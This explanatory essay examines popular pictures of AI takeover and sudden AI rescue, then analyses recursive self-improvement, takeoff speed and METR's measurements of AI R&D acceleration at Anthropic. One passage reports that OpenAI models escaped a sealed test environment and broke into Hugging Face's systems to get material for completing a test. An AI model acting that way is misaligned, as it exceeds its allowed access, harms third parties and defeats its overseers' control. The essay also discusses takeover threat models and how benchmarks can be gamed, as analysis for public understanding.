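# Robots taking over while humans sit idle, and AI suddenly solving the world's problems: what each picture assumes

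## The two pictures and the claims inside them

Popular discussion of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often features two pictures of the future. In one, machines seize control of society while people, with no work left to do, look on. In the other, an enormously intelligent machine appears and soon cures the diseases and answers the scientific questions that people have struggled with for generations. People often dismiss both pictures on the grounds that today's AI is far from a general problem-solver and will not suddenly fix everything, so neither the catastrophe nor the rescue is near.

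The two pictures tend to conflate AI capability with AI takeover. The *capability* of an AI system is what it can do, as distinct from what people use it for or what power it holds. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control, suddenly or gradually, over the decisions that shape society in a way people can no longer reverse. A highly capable system may hold no power, and a takeover as defined here does not require a war.

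### Revolt and smothering care

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that combines a robot takeover with human idleness. It derives from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. The play's title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial workers on an island. The robots have bodies of synthetic flesh and can be mistaken for people. They are cheap, industry everywhere depends on them, and the factory's managers regard them as appliances. Ten years after the opening scene, the world economy rests on robot labour and human births are in decline. The robots then revolt, storm the factory and kill everyone in it except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

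During the siege the characters come to see the universality of the robots as the danger. They wonder whether they should have built national robots, who could not have understood one another across languages and so could not have joined forces. The victors have a weakness too. Helena, who first came to the island to campaign for the robots' freedom, has burned the formula for making them, and the robot government has to beg Alquist to rediscover it. He knows too little biochemistry to manage it. Čapek's robots can exterminate humanity, then, but they cannot do the one piece of science on which their own future depends. (Čapek did not intend a plain prophecy of doom. Two robots fall in love at the end, Alquist gives the world into their charge, and the critics who found only pessimism in the play disappointed its author.)

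Jack Williamson, an American science fiction writer, published "With Folded Hands ..." in 1947. Its main character, Underhill, sells simple household robots in a small town until small black robots open a competing shop. They call themselves humanoids and follow one Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer their services free, replace the police officers and bank tellers, and put Underhill out of business. To guard people from harm, the humanoids forbid anything that might endanger them, scrutinise everything they do, and lobotomise those who resist so that they will be happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he wanted machines that nobody could use to do harm. He and Underhill try to stop them and fail. Sledge returns from surgery content and without a memory of his past. Underhill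 sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

Williamson said in 1991 that he wrote the story under the shadow of the atomic bomb, because he felt that people might build things with the best intentions and cause disaster. He also traced it to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, terrified of the surroundings, kept him in a crib for too long.

Čapek's robots stop obeying people, whereas Williamson's humanoids follow their directive exactly, and the directive itself causes the harm. In *R.U.R.* people hand over their work years before they lose control, while in Williamson's town the humanoids take over first and then impose idleness. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* argues that the real problem is AI that becomes very good at achieving something other than what people want, which is much closer to Williamson's story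 than to Čapek's. It also dismisses the Hollywood idea of machines that spontaneously turn evil.

### The last invention

The classic statement of the hopeful picture is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

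Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the full passage, including this condition. An online collection, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, omits the condition, so the sentence reads as purely good news. The same collection includes Good's judgment that it was more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

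An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is more concrete about what the explosion would deliver. Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a little more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Scientific development would become "explosive", meaning far faster than ever before. Medicine would make "giant strides every month", and the people who had previously done the research might find themselves in a minor role. Good also expected overpopulation once disease was gone, and unemployment once the main machines had designed efficient robots. He looked to the machines for political and economic advice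 on the problems they had created. He thought there should eventually be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. Čapek's besieged managers had feared such a union, but Good proposed it as a possible route to world government. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

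Good had already put both pictures into one paragraph a few years before, at the end of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He described a machine good enough to design a better one. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter. The important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Williamson's humanoids, which appeared eleven years before the lecture, have that aim.

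The lecture also contains an argument for sudden change that does not depend on machines designing machines. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it neared a critical size. If so, the world would go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a very short time. He welcomed work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt. The passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is now called *takeoff*. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or decades. Usage varies, and Fortune (2025) explains the term as the moment when AI begins to improve itself.

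Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed a similar idea to Good's when he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) takes its definition of the word from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 used it for the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control events. Altman expected the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

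Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to find material that would help them complete the test. The models were working as an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, responded to a post about the incident and other advances with almost the same words as Altman, "We are in the Singularity," so the phrase is now used to express both hope and alarm.

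Altman's version of the idea, however, is milder than Good's or Vinge's. In June 2025 he published a blog post titled "The Gentle Singularity", which led Fortune to place him among those who expect a slow or fairly slow takeoff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts his view with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term "singularity" in 2005 and expects an unmistakable break. Altman thinks the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life still looks normal. That makes his claim rather hard to test, since almost any new capability could count as a sign that the singularity has arrived.

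### The reply to both

"The machines are not waking up," Riemer and Peter wrote in response to Altman. They argue that the model that broke into Hugging Face did not change as a result, because the numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour stay fixed once training ends. A better model requires another training run, which people start. They also say the model has no goals of its own, since people supply the goal and the software around the model feeds it back in at every step. They reject the comparison implied by the word "surpass" because, in their view, human and machine abilities don't fall on a single scale. A machine can beat nearly everyone at drafting a contract and fail at something any child can do. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment was one part of a singularity, but that the AI would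 also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

These objections concern current AI, so they would not apply to a sufficiently different system. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that also covers future AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They criticize both the utopian and the dystopian visions for treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

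Narayanan and Kapoor intend the phrase "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat the technology. The prediction separates them from the popular reply, since the world they describe contains AI far more advanced than today's. Its effects in that world are limited largely by the pace of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. They expect people to keep working, with a growing share of their jobs consisting of controlling AI. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as writers usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea. They present this as the outcome they think most typical, without giving probabilities, and leave open what might come afterwards.

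Many people disagree with their view. One of them, in the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology*, suspects that it remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting that too.

### Four claims

Good states his argument in a few sentences, which makes it easy to find what the pictures assume. It contains four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

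One claim is that AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months. I. J. Good infers this from the idea that machines could design better machines. But his conclusion also requires each improvement to make the next one come quickly enough, which he doesn't show.

*One system is good at everything.* Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, and the company in Čapek's play is called Rossum's Universal Robots. A system could fall short of this and still be formidable, as Čapek's robots were even though they could not reproduce the formula for making more robots.

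Both pictures assume that intelligence turns readily into results or power. In the hopeful picture, medicine advances quickly because something very clever is working on it. An associate editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay questioned this assumption in a bracketed note at the end, saying that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make any progress on them. In the dark picture, intelligence leads to power. Čapek's robots take it by siege, while Williamson's humanoids begin to gain it by working for free.

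*People step back.* This can mean that they stop working or that they stop making decisions, and either can happen without the other. Someone with no job can still vote, sit on a board or switch off a machine, and someone can be busy all day carrying out decisions that an AI system made.

| Claim | Takeover with idle people | Sudden rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps | Only if the takeover is sudden | Yes |
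| One system is good at everything | For complete idleness, yes; for control alone, perhaps not | Yes, if one machine is to solve every kind of problem |
| Intelligence turns readily into results or power | Yes, into power | Yes, into results |
| People step back | Yes, as a cause (Čapek) or as a consequence (Williamson) | They must let the machines do the research; idleness is a by-product |

Showing that AI capability climbs slowly would rule out the rescue as people usually imagine it, because a rescue that takes fifty years isn't sudden. It would rule out only those versions of the takeover in which everything happens at once, since robots could still take over gradually across the same fifty years.

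## Whether capability jumps or climbs: AI that improves AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines that design better machines. This is now called *recursive self-improvement*: AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. The term covers both a single machine rewriting itself overnight and thousands of copies of a model writing code and running experiments inside a company while people decide what to train next.

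In either form, the process is a loop in which research effort raises capability and more capable AI adds to the research effort. But improvements get harder to find, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Good assumed that the loop would overcome this.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, each later doubling needs f times as much research effort as the one before it, and each doubling multiplies the effort available by e. Each doubling then takes f/e times as long as the last. If f is 1.5 and e is 2, the ratio is 0.75, and the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. The infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. If f is 2.5 instead, the ratio is 1.25 and each doubling takes longer than the last. AI still doubles the effort available each time, but the effort needed grows faster.

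The value of e may also be lower than 2. AI research needs computing power ("compute") as well as ideas, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If AI doubles the amount of thinking in a laboratory but the number of chips stays the same, many of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested. Compute is then a *bottleneck*, something that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other parts become. If this bottleneck holds e down to 1.3, progress slows even with f at 1.5.

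| Effort each doubling needs (f) | Effort each doubling adds (e) | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Speeds up; the series sums to 48 months |
| 2.5 | 2 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | Slows down |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 12, 13.8, 16, 18.4 | Slows down |
| 1.5 | 1 (AI adds nothing) | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down sharply |

In the last two rows, the fourth doubling takes about 18 months with e at 1.3 and more than 40 months without any help from AI. So AI can speed up AI research a great deal without causing an explosion, and evidence of a speedup doesn't by itself show that an explosion has begun.

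The model's assumptions must fail somewhere before month 48, because they imply that capability becomes infinite at that point. In the example, the tenth doubling takes about 27 days and the twentieth about a day and a half, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Riemer and Peter point out that a better model requires another training run. This sets a minimum time for each turn of the loop, though it doesn't stop the loop. The value of f would also rise as software approached the best performance that a given set of chips allows.

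But they may fail rather late. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The acceleration then ends after nine doublings, at around month 44, with capability at 512 times its starting level and still doubling every month. This would be a fast takeoff even though nothing becomes infinite. An argument that growth can't go on forever doesn't establish how many doublings happen before something stops them, which is what matters in practice.

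There are two complications. First, capability has no natural unit, so "doubling" needs a definition. Modellers usually measure software efficiency, which has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. This makes 2 a natural value for e once AI does all of the research, because each doubling lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. It also means that a doubling might consist of twice as many copies of the same AI, which is less dramatic than an AI twice as clever. Second, companies keep buying chips and hiring people. This spending also raises e, but AI research doesn't cause it, at least not directly. A company could double its models' capability every year by spending much more every year.

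### Estimates of f and e

Eth and Davidson wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask what would happen if AI could do all of the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. If it is below 1, progress fizzles out. Saying that r is above 1 is the same as saying that f is smaller than e, with e equal to 2 and f equal to 2 to the power 1/r. They tentatively conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

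Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2 for r and treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. In terms of f, the central value is about 1.8 and the range runs from 5.7 down to 1.2, which includes both an explosion and a fizzle. If the research is fully automated, they estimate about a 60% chance that the loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

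Their central value for r, 1.2, is only slightly above the borderline, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the whole series would take about nine years, and hardly anyone would notice the acceleration for the first few years. If full automation shortened the first doubling to six weeks, the same series would take only a little over a year. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over, as well as on whether progress then keeps accelerating.

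The compute bottleneck is a weak point in these estimates. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. They fitted two statistical models. In the first, labour and compute can replace each other, so adding AI researchers would sustain progress even with a fixed stock of chips. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier AI models and finds that laboratories need labour and compute together. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on a modelling choice that is hard to check from outside.

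Whitfill returned to the subject in July 2026, in a note with Tom Cunningham on the economics of recursive self-improvement for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The note introduces a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research, and it treats as a separate question whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In the table above, AI accelerates research in the first three rows, but the acceleration sustains itself only in the first.

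The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public competition, gives a rough idea of f. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible on eight chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes by January 2025, nearly four halvings in eight months. By the following autumn it was still about 2.3 minutes, less than half of another halving. Nobody measured the effort behind each record, so these times don't give a value for f, but the slowdown is what one would expect if contributors found the easy improvements first. A METR note on the speedrun from April 2026 classifies the contributions as the work of people or of AI agents. This breakdown is relevant to e, because progress can speed up again if agents supply enough new attempts. However, the speedrun suits agents unusually well, because each attempt takes minutes and produces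 a single number.

### Chollet's and Chiang's objections

Some critics think the loop misdescribes intelligence, whatever the values of f and e. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. In his view, an octopus with a human brain would not be clever, most people with extraordinarily high IQs don't lead extraordinary lives, and a person who grows up without language or culture achieves very little. He also argued that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings.

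In terms of the loop, Chollet argues that e is small. This is a serious possibility, and the compute bottleneck is a special case of it. But today's AI already has surroundings. Its developers train it on a large share of what civilisation has written, and when it works as an agent it has a browser, a command line and sometimes a data centre. Most of what an AI researcher needs is already on a computer. The objection is stronger in biology or politics, where much of what anyone needs to know isn't written down.

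Chollet also points out that recursive self-improvement already exists. Science produces instruments and methods that make later science more productive, yet its progress looks roughly linear to him despite enormous growth in the number of scientists. This is evidence that f is large. It is weaker evidence about e, because a discovery in physics doesn't produce new physicists, who take some twenty-five years to raise and educate, whereas a company with a better model can start running many copies of it the same week. A loop with such a short delay would probably behave differently from the history of science, although it could still have the same diminishing returns.

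The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for The New Yorker. He observes that no person has ever used their intelligence to redesign their own mind into a better one, and that we have no reason to think someone a little cleverer would manage it. He gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into a fast program. It can translate its own source code and so become faster, but repeating the process produces the same program, with no further improvement.

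The compiler example is a good reason not to assume that each improvement makes the next one possible. In the loop, f has become infinite after one step. But the comparison with human minds is weaker than it seems, because nobody can redesign a brain and grow a new adult within days to test the change. AI developers routinely do something similar with models. They don't understand a model's inner workings very well, but they can change how they train it, measure the result and keep what helps. An AI system that assists with this work is helping to build a successor, and it doesn't need to understand its own workings any better than the engineers do.

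Chiang accepts that people have collectively bootstrapped their way to greater abilities over many generations, by inventing tools that help everyone invent more. He takes this to show that the process happens in civilisations, not in individual minds. I think this leaves room for an AI company to do the same, because a company is a small piece of civilisation and the process requires only that its people and machines together get better at research. Chiang's argument therefore works well against Good's single ultraintelligent machine, but rather poorly against a company with ten thousand AI agents.

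### Signs of acceleration in public data

If the loop were strong, AI progress should eventually accelerate. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Epoch fitted several curves to the historical data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Comparing predictions matters because a more flexible curve will nearly always match past data more closely. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration.

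Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People introduced this technique, and a single new technique can speed up progress without AI improving AI. The test is therefore evidence against a constant pace of progress, but only weak evidence that AI caused the change.

The available benchmarks of AI research are also suggestive but not decisive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

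### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, got some of that evidence in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on work its staff did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and records of how much code people merged and how much the company spent on running agents.

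The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

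The confidence interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is. Bot Mutiny reports that under other reasonable choices of analysis the figure ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration at all, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Under the first explanation part of the acceleration is an illusion. METR also warns, as Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report, that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and not to messier work. (Ramez Naam's comparison of the charts with real research work raises the same doubt.)

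Much of the acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the technical documentation for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models. That explanation makes sense, but it also means the higher figure depends heavily on a few recent data points.

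Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's study, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are what one would need to estimate f and e. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

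METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed. But a company that wanted only to impress investors probably wouldn't have invited a group whose main concern is catastrophic risk. METR itself says that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

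METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second report it published that day, gives some reason to think that Anthropic isn't alone in this judgment. METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

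Taken at face value, the figure means that progress doubles in speed, so ten years of progress would take five, which is still a climb rather than a jump. The fast takeoff in the popular pictures would require progress ten or a hundred times faster than before, so the figure matters mainly for what it implies about the next few years.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

That depends first on how much of the acceleration AI has caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though Anthropic's compute kept growing, so chips are still an outside contribution to the loop. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up and Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its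 former rate, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the former one.

So far AI has mostly sped up research by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. While people still direct the work, their time is a bottleneck, so e will tend to stay below its value under full automation. It could rise quite sharply once people are no longer needed. Forethought's estimates apply to the period after full automation, which METR's measurements predate.

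Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

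If the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be evidence against an explosion. A twelvefold increase in effort would have less than doubled the pace, which would suggest a severe bottleneck. But it seems more likely that the figure is much too high, in which case it is weak evidence either way.

A less subjective measure is how much code people merge into the company's working software. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and made standard economic assumptions about how coding combines with the rest of the job. In all of his models, coding agents alone more than doubled output. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude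 checked the mathematics but no second person did. The assumption about code quality seems the most doubtful to me, since AI can produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Even if we had an accurate figure for researchers' output, we still wouldn't know how much of it the available compute can turn into better models.

All of these figures are consistent with either a self-sustaining loop or a large one-time gain. If AI tools made every researcher twice as effective in a single year but never improved as research assistants after that, progress would double in speed and then slow again as problems became harder. The first year of a self-sustaining loop could look almost identical, with progress also doubling in speed, but progress would then keep accelerating without extra chips or staff.

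An absence of bottlenecks would be the best evidence that the rate will keep rising, and METR's findings on this are somewhat alarming. Its researchers saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithmic progress, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and they concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But their understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as they got more detailed information, and they say they aren't confident in their current assessment. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't make a better one. Based on the study, I think a modest acceleration through AI is quite likely, but the ratio of f to e is almost as uncertain as it was before.

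### How forecasters moved

Before November, most informed estimates were lower than METR's. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Research engineering is only one part of research, so this figure implies a smaller gain in overall progress. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

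In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi collected reactions to the study and says that it moved many people towards shorter timelines, meaning earlier dates for very advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research led by AI, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection is far from his earlier position and considerably sooner than OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, though a company's target differs from an extrapolation.

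Extrapolating the share of research that AI leads is risky, because AI presumably takes over the easiest tasks first, and the last few per cent may take as long as all the rest. The trend could still hold, as many trends in AI have held for longer than critics expected. But Todd's dates are when automation would arrive if nothing slowed it, and METR was least confident about whether anything will.

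thezvi himself moved only a little. He had already expected something like METR's result, and he was surprised mainly that so many others had not. By his account, progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI research automates itself over the course of that year, and a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also lists the ways in which this could turn out to be wrong, including mistaken estimates and bottlenecks that nobody has yet hit. McCandlish likewise had little reason to change his mind, as many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summed up his view by saying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

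Some of the disagreement was open to evidence from the start. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before the study, says its author would substantially shorten his timelines if he learned that the uplift was much higher than he expected, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it were much lower. METR's result doesn't quite meet his condition, because it concerns the pace of the whole company's progress and he was writing about the productivity of individual employees. The two can differ by a large factor when compute is scarce.

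Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because they think firms and institutions will adopt it slowly. Benchmark scores inside one company could grow twice as fast without speeding up that adoption. Results like the study's bear more on their rejection of fast takeoff. One year of growth at twice the old rate is compatible with that position, but it would be much harder to defend if the rate doubled again the following year without a matching surge in chips or staff.

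## How far test scores carry over into real work

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may not extend to work that a computer can't grade. Rising benchmark scores therefore don't show whether AI is becoming the general problem-solver that both pictures require or is mainly getting better at tests.

Someone who passes a hard accounting exam can usually also make sense of a muddled email from a client, because human abilities tend to come together. Brooks (2017), a roboticist and long-standing critic of predictions about AI, lists confusing performance with competence among seven common mistakes. People judge one another's competence from a single performance, and they do the same with machines, even though machines' abilities come in quite different combinations.

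### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length means the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It plots the model's success rate against the human times and fits a falling curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

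A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks in this collection that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. It doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time.

A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because models succeed more often on shorter tasks. The size of the gap depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, and the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives 4 hours at 80%. If the first figure is exactly 16, the odds of success double each time the task length halves. They are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 4 hours. Extending the same curve gives 95% at about 50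 minutes and 99% at just under 10 minutes.

METR doesn't publish horizons for 95% or 99%, so those last two figures are extrapolated. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at the higher rates. Such data would be difficult to get because if one task in fifty has a fault that makes it impossible, no model can score above 98%. Whether 50% is low depends on how serious a failure would be. It would be unacceptable for an air traffic controller, but a programmer who can test a result in seconds can let a model try three times, which gives an 87.5% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

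Estimating a time horizon also requires tasks that the model fails. Once a model succeeds at almost everything in the collection, the point where its success rate falls to half lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of them. METR has called values above 16 hours unreliable with its older tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered a decisive range of a few hours, and that METR had published what each one was about. Most were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, so a company could raise its models' horizon by training on similar material. It might well do so without trying to game the chart, since customers pay for both skills.

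Adding longer tasks is expensive, because timing a five-week task means paying a skilled person, and preferably several, for five weeks. METR still extended the collection in November 2026. The full title of the report on the new results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

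*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can handle still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Estimates of how long a task takes a person are less reliable than measured times, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts a model's result by only one doubling, or less than four months of progress. That is small compared with a trend that has run for years. The larger uncertainty is whether the tasks resemble the work that people want done.

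### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks are hard partly because more can go wrong. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Steps at which success falls to 80% |
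|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 27.4 | 8.8 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 22 |

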